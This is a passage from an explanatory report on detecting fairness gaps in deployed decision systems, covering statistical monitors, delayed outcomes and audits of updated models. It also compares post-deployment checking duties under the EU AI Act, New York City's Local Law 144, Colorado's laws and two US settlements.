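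An ordinary average of the observed scores would lag behind the group's current average, because each loan changes the scores being measured. The monitor corrects for this with a rule for how much each event changes the group's average. Suppose a group has ten people, and each repayment raises one person's score by 1 point and the group's average by 0.1. Three applicants with scores of 5, 7 and 6 borrow and repay in turn. The monitor subtracts the earlier changes in the group's average from each score, which gives 5, 6.9 and 5.8, with an average of 5.9. It then adds back the two changes that came before the third loan to estimate the group's average at that time, 6.1. It also calculates a margin of error.

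In simulated lending, the monitor's estimates matched the true difference, and each update took about three millionths of a second. In the long run, a policy that maximised the bank's reward produced a smaller difference in scores between groups than one that equalised true-positive rates, which agrees with research on the delayed effects of fair lending. The monitor can detect this as it happens, but only if its rule for how scores change is correct. The simulation also assumes that borrowers repay or default immediately, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

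The monitor guarantees that its range is correct with, say, 95% probability at any one moment, but not at all moments together. Raising an alarm the first time the range excludes zero therefore has the same problem as repeated monthly tests, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) offers some monitors with this weaker guarantee and others whose error bounds hold at all times at once, which is the guarantee an alarm needs.

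*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool designed to make such rules easy to write. The user enters a formula for the gap and a limit on it, and the tool plots the gap and marks each violation. One rule about predictions of reoffending, which has to wait two years for each outcome, takes 13 lines in this tool, down from 30 in the same team's earlier case study, *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

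FairMon compares the estimated gap with the limit without adjusting for the number of tests, so it can give frequent false alarms when data are scarce. The user can reduce these by pulling early estimates towards an expected rate. For example, if the expected rate is 50% and the tool gives it the same weight as 20 past decisions, a group with two approvals out of two has an estimated approval rate of (2 + 10)/(2 + 20), or about 55%, instead of 100%. This makes estimates for small groups more stable, but it also makes any real gap look smaller until enough data arrive.

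FairMon's tests, unlike most tests of alarms, included a real system in operation. The researchers used the EU's public database of content-moderation decisions to follow Google Play during December 2025. Software made more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. The researchers suggest a shortage of moderators fluent in some languages as one possible explanation, but they can't confirm it from the database. Because the share can change at weekends, a monitor should compare whole weeks.

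### Outcomes that arrive late

An alarm based on calibration or true-positive rates has to wait for repayment outcomes. Suppose the gap widens in January and the monitor needs four monthly observations. If outcomes were known immediately, the alarm would come at the end of April, after 2,000 decisions per group. If the loans run for a year, it comes a year later, after 8,000 decisions per group.

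To get a warning before loans end, the lender should compare loans of the same age, for example by the share of each group that missed a payment in the first three months. Using all the outcomes known so far could mislead the lender. Six months into a one-year loan, some borrowers have defaulted but nobody has finished repaying, so every known outcome is a default. If one group borrowed more recently than the other, the difference in timing would look like a difference in risk. Comparing early missed payments works only if they predict default equally well in both groups.

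Even after the wait for outcomes, the data leave out declined applicants, because outcomes are observed only for people who were approved (the selective labels problem). Audits of true-positive rates have even fewer usable cases, because only people who have the outcome count. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that these audits needed far more data than audits of selection rates.

Ferrara describes monitoring without outcomes as very challenging and points to theorems that limit what anyone can infer. An estimate is possible under strong assumptions. Asiaee and Aryan suggest forecasting changes in fairness from estimates of each group's outcome rate. If a group's error rates have not changed, their formula from the first section gives that rate without any new outcomes:

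π = (selection rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

When the share of repayers in group B fell to 50% and error rates stayed the same, the selection rate was 50.5%. The formula gives (0.505 − 0.251)/(0.758 − 0.251), or the correct 50%. In the scenario where steady incomes became rarer, half of group B would also repay, but the selection rate was 40%. The formula then gives 29% because the error rates changed too, and no one could detect this mistake from the decisions alone.

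### Choosing the reference period

Every drift alarm compares current data with data from an earlier period. If the lender compares each month with the month before, a gap that grows by 1 point a month will never look unusual, although it will be 12 points wider after a year. A fixed reference period would expose this trend, but it can cause repeated alarms after a known permanent change or when the reference months fall in an unusual season.

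The reference period also determines how much variation counts as normal. Roy and colleagues set their alarm levels from eight windows at the start of each run. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of their three simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The gap had varied more in the population with the missed shifts, so its alarm level was higher. An owner who tunes an alarm on one population and uses it on another may therefore get a very different error rate. Roy and colleagues advise choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate first, then setting the alarm level on data from the deployment, and repeating this when the population changes.

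An alarm that detects only change will miss unfairness that was already present during the reference period. The nine models that Narla's monitor flagged at once would have passed a check for change, because their gaps were large from the start. A lender can use a fixed tolerance to catch gaps like these and also compare each gap with its past values to catch one that is growing but still within the tolerance.

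### Auditing a model that keeps being updated

If an auditor waits for an alarm after each update, a bad update affects people before the alarm goes off. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask whether an auditor could approve some updates in advance. The model's owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and names the family of models that it might use next, such as all random forests of a certain size. The auditor estimates the current gap in selection rates and looks for models in the family that have the same gap. A weak audit only has to find one such model, while a strong audit has to find all of them.

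The amount of data required depends on how many different patterns of selection across the two groups the family of models can produce. Ajarra and Basu measure this with the *SP dimension*, named after statistical parity, or equal selection rates. For example, a straight line can divide three people into accepted and rejected in eight ways. If two of them belong to one group, Ajarra and Basu count only five of these ways as distinct, because it doesn't matter which member of a group the model selects. They proved that the SP dimension is never larger than the standard measure of how hard a family is to learn, so an auditor doesn't have to reconstruct the model to check its gap. The sample needed still grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times the data. A family flexible enough to produce every possible pattern can't be audited this way.

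The experiments replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points on criminal-justice data and 0.8 points on student data. The theory assumes that the population stays the same while the model changes, so an approved update could still become unfair when the population drifts, and the owner would need an alarm as well.

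### Looking for the cause

An alarm shows that a gap has probably passed a limit, but not why. If the lender's selection-rate gap grows from 6 to 20 points, an employer may have moved its staff to casual contracts, a new form may record income differently, or an engineer may have changed the model. Each can produce the same series of gaps, and the same CUSUM or wealth. The right response depends on the cause.

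Automatically diagnosing the cause of a disparity is risky. Roy and colleagues built a test that changed some of a model's inputs to see whether the model or faulty outcome records had caused a disparity. It classified all 144 cases correctly when there was at most one cause and the researchers had specified which inputs to examine. When both causes were present, it identified only the model in 21 runs and only the records in 27. When the model was at fault but the test examined the wrong inputs, it did not identify the model in any of 48 runs, and in 36 of them it reported no material disparity.

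Other records can narrow down the possible causes. Comparing the model with a frozen copy would show the effect of an update. The lender can also compare each group's inputs with those from the reference period, and check whether forms, staff instructions or prices changed around the date the gap began to grow. In CUSUM, the last time C was at zero before the alarm gives a rough estimate of that date.

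## Laws and guidance on checking systems after deployment

Laws that require checks on decision models usually call for them at set intervals, after a change to the system, or in response to data from its use. Liu compared several such rules and found none that timed audits according to changes in the market around the model.

A company sells an employer a system that buys space for job advertisements. The system bids the same for men and women, and at its launch in January it reaches 800 of each. In April a clothing retailer starts to outbid it for some of the women, as in the auction described earlier. Nobody has changed the system, but it now reaches 800 men and 500 women, so the impact ratio has fallen from 1.00 to 0.63.

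| Rule | What triggers a check | Position in December 2026 | Would it reveal the skew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, monitoring | Data from use | Little practical effect before December 2027 | Only if someone has planned to count the audience by sex |
| EU AI Act, new assessment | A substantial modification | Little practical effect before December 2027 | No |
| New York City, bias audit | The calendar (yearly) | In force | No, it covers only people who apply |
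| Colorado's 2024 act | Deployment, the calendar (yearly) and substantial modifications | Repealed before it took effect | Possibly, but up to a year late |
| Colorado's 2026 act | An adverse decision about a person | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Very unlikely |
| SafeRent settlement | A new score | Approved in November 2024 | No |
| Meta settlement | The calendar (every four months) | Term was due to end in June 2026 | Yes, for advertisements it covered |

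### What the EU AI Act requires

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The annex names systems that place targeted job advertisements. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops or sells a system its *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. In the example, the advertising company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

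Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must follow a written plan, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. The monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which do not include equal results for men and women. The explicit requirement on bias covers the data used to train, validate and test the system. For an advertising system, these data need not include any retailer's bids. The Act also requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights, which could justify counting an advertisement's audience by sex, but only if the provider has thought of that risk.

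Article 72 also requires an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems "where relevant". If the retailer uses automated bidding software, a regulator could argue that the provider should have studied how rival bids affect its audience. The clause wouldn't apply if a marketing manager had set the higher bid manually, although the effect on women would be the same.

*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, also requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use. In the example, the employer would find the gap in April if the instructions required a weekly check of the audience by sex, but could follow the instructions and still miss the gap if they covered only clicks and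 costs.

The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months. An employer that deleted them after six months might discover the gap in August and no longer have the January figures. Banks have a lighter duty, because the Act treats them as meeting the monitoring requirement if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This would cover a platform that learns from men's clicks to show mechanic vacancies mostly to men, the concern raised in the Dutch case. It would not cover a model that no longer learns, even if its decisions create a feedback loop, as when the high interest rates it sets cause the defaults it predicts. It also would not cover the retailer's bids, which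 don't depend on the advertising system's outputs. Article 15 separately requires resilience to errors and faults in the environment, but a higher bid is not an error or a fault.

Before release, a high-risk system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, outside bodies assess only biometric systems, so the advertising company would assess its own. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which *Recital 128* describes as a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change in the system's intended purpose. A rival's new budget would therefore not require a new assessment. Neither would changes that a learning system makes to itself, if the provider specified them in the first assessment.

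The Act also provides for *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies develop and test systems under official supervision for a limited time before release. These are broader than the sandbox tests described earlier because they may include live pilots, or trials in real-world conditions. Article 60 also allows providers to run such trials outside a sandbox. In the example, any trial that ended before April would have shown equal audiences. A real-world trial could have revealed the skew if the retailer had already been bidding and someone had counted the audience by sex.

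### When the EU duties apply

The European Union postponed many of these duties in July 2026. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out the new dates:

| Duty | Date |
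|---|---|
| Each member state has a working regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans | 2 September 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Requirements for high-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The deployer's duties in Article 26 follow the dates in the third and fourth rows. The date for post-market monitoring is less clear. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, and the monitoring rule, Article 72, is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats monitoring as compulsory since 2 August 2026 for most of the products in Annex I. The same reasoning would apply to the uses in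 Annex III and to the rule on new assessments, which is in a later section of Chapter III.

Providers have little to monitor yet, because Article 72 requires them to check compliance with requirements that don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Systems that go on sale before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. If the advertising system went on sale in November 2027 and its design stayed the same, the company would never have to monitor it under the Act. The exemption therefore favours old, unchanged models, even though their environment has had the most time to change.

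The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. After that deadline passed, the amendment replaced the requirement with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, that includes a voluntary template. The change was meant to give providers more freedom to design their own monitoring. If the template covered disparities between groups, a provider that left them out would at least be doing so deliberately.

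If the advertising system belonged to a very large platform such as Facebook, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it instead of a national authority. The office would start from the risk assessments and audits that such platforms already carry out under the EU's Digital Services Act. The amendment also allows national equality bodies to request documents through the authority that supervises a system. This could help in cases like the Dutch and French complaints, where outsiders had to buy advertisements to get evidence. However, a company can hand over audience counts only if it has kept them.

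### New York City's annual audit

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. The law doesn't require the employer to act on a poor result.

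The audit would miss the skew in the example because the city's rules cover only people who have applied for a job. Suppose 10% of the people who see the advertisement apply, and the employer invites a quarter of the applicants to an interview. Before April, 20 men and 20 women get interviews, but afterwards the number of women falls to about 12 while the number of men stays the same. The selection rate among applicants is still 25% for both sexes, so the audit's impact ratio is 1.00.

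Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students check 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall within its definition, and outsiders can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that has ignored the law.

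The city's enforcement has also been weak. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller's office found that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Colorado's repealed assessments

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required an impact assessment when an organisation put a high-risk system into use, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. In the example, the January assessment would have found equal audiences, and by the time the next one was due a year later, women would have been at a disadvantage for nine months.

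The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original's start date of 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law removes the impact assessments and, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It is due to start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

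Colorado's new law relies on individuals to notice problems. When an automated tool contributes to a decision against someone about a job, loan, home or public benefit, the deployer must explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Developers must tell deployers about material updates, and both must keep records of their compliance for three years.

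These rights could help a rejected loan applicant whose recorded income was wrong. They would not reveal a gap between groups unless someone compared many cases, which the law doesn't require. They are even less useful to a woman who never saw a job advertisement, since she has no decision to challenge.

### SafeRent and federal enforcement

A court settlement can require checks where legislation doesn't. SafeRent Solutions sells scores that landlords use to screen tenants. Applicants with housing vouchers sued the company, alleging that its scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic renters, and a federal court approved a settlement in November 2024. Liu notes that the settlement requires a third party to validate any new screening score before SafeRent uses it.

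Validation can catch a bad score before it affects anyone, but it happens only once. A similar rule for the advertising system would have produced a favourable report in January. By contrast, Meta's 2022 settlement required the company to measure the audiences of housing advertisements while they ran, so its figures would have reflected the effect of a rival's later bids.

The SafeRent case began as a private lawsuit, and such suits have become more important because the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the law against unintended discrimination. American lawyers call such discrimination *disparate impact*, which is close to the European concept of indirect discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give this enforcement low priority. The federal employment commission told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September,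 and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in federally funded programmes.

The order did not change the underlying statutes, so workers and tenants can still sue under federal employment and housing law. But a private plaintiff first has to discover the disparity, usually without access to the company's data.

### A working monitoring process

Most of these rules leave the practical work to the organisation. In their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao and colleagues describe what makes that work difficult. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, which brought together experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from universities and companies. Although they focused mainly on generative AI, they consider the concepts relevant to other models. They divide monitoring into six categories:

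- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether the service runs consistently.
- **Human factors:** whether people can understand the system and get good results from it.
- **Security:** whether it can withstand attacks and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws and other rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects benefit people.

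The advertising system would do well in the first four categories even after April, because it buys clicks at an acceptable price, runs without interruption and behaves as described in its manual. Someone would find the gap only by checking for it under compliance or large-scale impacts. One workshop participant asked how to tell whether some groups were being harmed more than others, and Rao and colleagues note that current practice lacks measures of benefits to people.

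A monitoring process needs an owner who understands the results. Participants said that qualified staff were hard to find, and that organisations without them could become overconfident. An article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, argues that an organisational chart isn't evidence of oversight. The organisation should be able to say who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers intervention and where to refer a problem. It should also keep a record of what happened. In the example, the owner might be the employer's recruitment manager, with a contact at the advertising company who can investigate causes.

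The owner then has to choose a measure. Participants were often unsure what to monitor. The advertising system is an easy case because counting men and women doesn't require waiting for a later outcome, unlike checking a hospital's or lender's predictions.

Participants also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. If the manager expects women to make up half the audience and receives counts for 500 people a week, chance would typically move women's share by about 2.2 percentage points. After the retailer arrives, the share falls to 38.5%. That drop is more than five times the typical chance variation, so one week's data would be enough to detect it. An alarm set at an impact ratio of 0.8, or a women's share of 44.4%, would catch this change and rarely go off by chance.

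Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they are a poor substitute for measuring how often problems occur. Participants expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, people may not know they can report a problem, and individuals may not notice a harm that is spread across thousands of people. A welfare applicant investigated for no reason can at least complain. Recording the applicant's group with each complaint, where the law allows, would help the agency notice a pattern.

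Finally, someone needs the authority to act. One participant said it was unclear what organisations planned to do when they detected an anomaly. Stopping the advertising system would end the disparity but also hide the job from everyone. In the invented auction, raising the bid from 20 to 30 cents reached all the women but increased the average price per click from 12 to about 16.5 cents. The manager therefore needs permission to spend more, and to pause the campaign if that doesn't work. The organisation should grant both permissions before the first alarm, when nobody is under pressure to explain the disparity away.

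### The case against heavier duties

Critics of mandatory monitoring object first to its cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that opponents of the 2024 act expected significant costs, and that many in the technology industry feared companies would avoid doing business in the state. Participants in the workshops also called comprehensive monitoring expensive, and some said administrative approval alone could delay a study by months.

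The strength of this objection depends on the system. An advertiser can often get audience counts by sex from the platform at almost no cost. A lender that wants to know whether it rejects creditworthy people has to make some loans that will probably fail, and a small hospital may need years of data to compare its patients. Imposing the same detailed duty on all of them would be wasteful. The EU's requirement of proportionate monitoring allows for these differences, but it also lets providers do very little.

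Privacy is a harder problem, because measuring a gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion and health, though not sex. The 2026 amendment allows more organisations to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data is not enough and strict safeguards are in place. Under the amendment, this permission does not create a duty for deployers to check for bias. Organisations must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner. This protects people's privacy but makes it harder to find out whether the same gap returns a year later. Keeping only totals for each group would preserve most of the information needed for monitoring.

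Monitoring can also expose an organisation to legal risk. If the employer's weekly figures show that few women saw its advertisement, a plaintiff may use them in court, whereas an employer that never counted has no such record. Rao and colleagues list legal exposure among the reasons companies share little information, and their participants said that organisations had few incentives to report incidents.

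The Dutch ruling reduces the advantage of not checking for discrimination, because a company that keeps no figures may be unable to rebut evidence from outsiders. The advantage is greater in the United States, where a plaintiff usually has to prove the disparity. According to Holland & Knight (2026), Colorado's new law voids contract clauses that would protect a company from the cost of its own discriminatory use of algorithmic tools, but this gives the company no extra reason to check for discrimination.

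Lawmakers could limit penalties for organisations that find a gap, report it and correct it promptly. Colorado already does something similar for breaches of the new law's own rules. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a fixable breach before taking action. Extending this to discrimination would encourage companies to look for it, but people already harmed might lose compensation unless the protection covered only government penalties. A general duty to keep basic counts would avoid that trade-off. Every employer would then have the same records, so those that monitored carefully would no longer face a greater legal risk than those that didn't.
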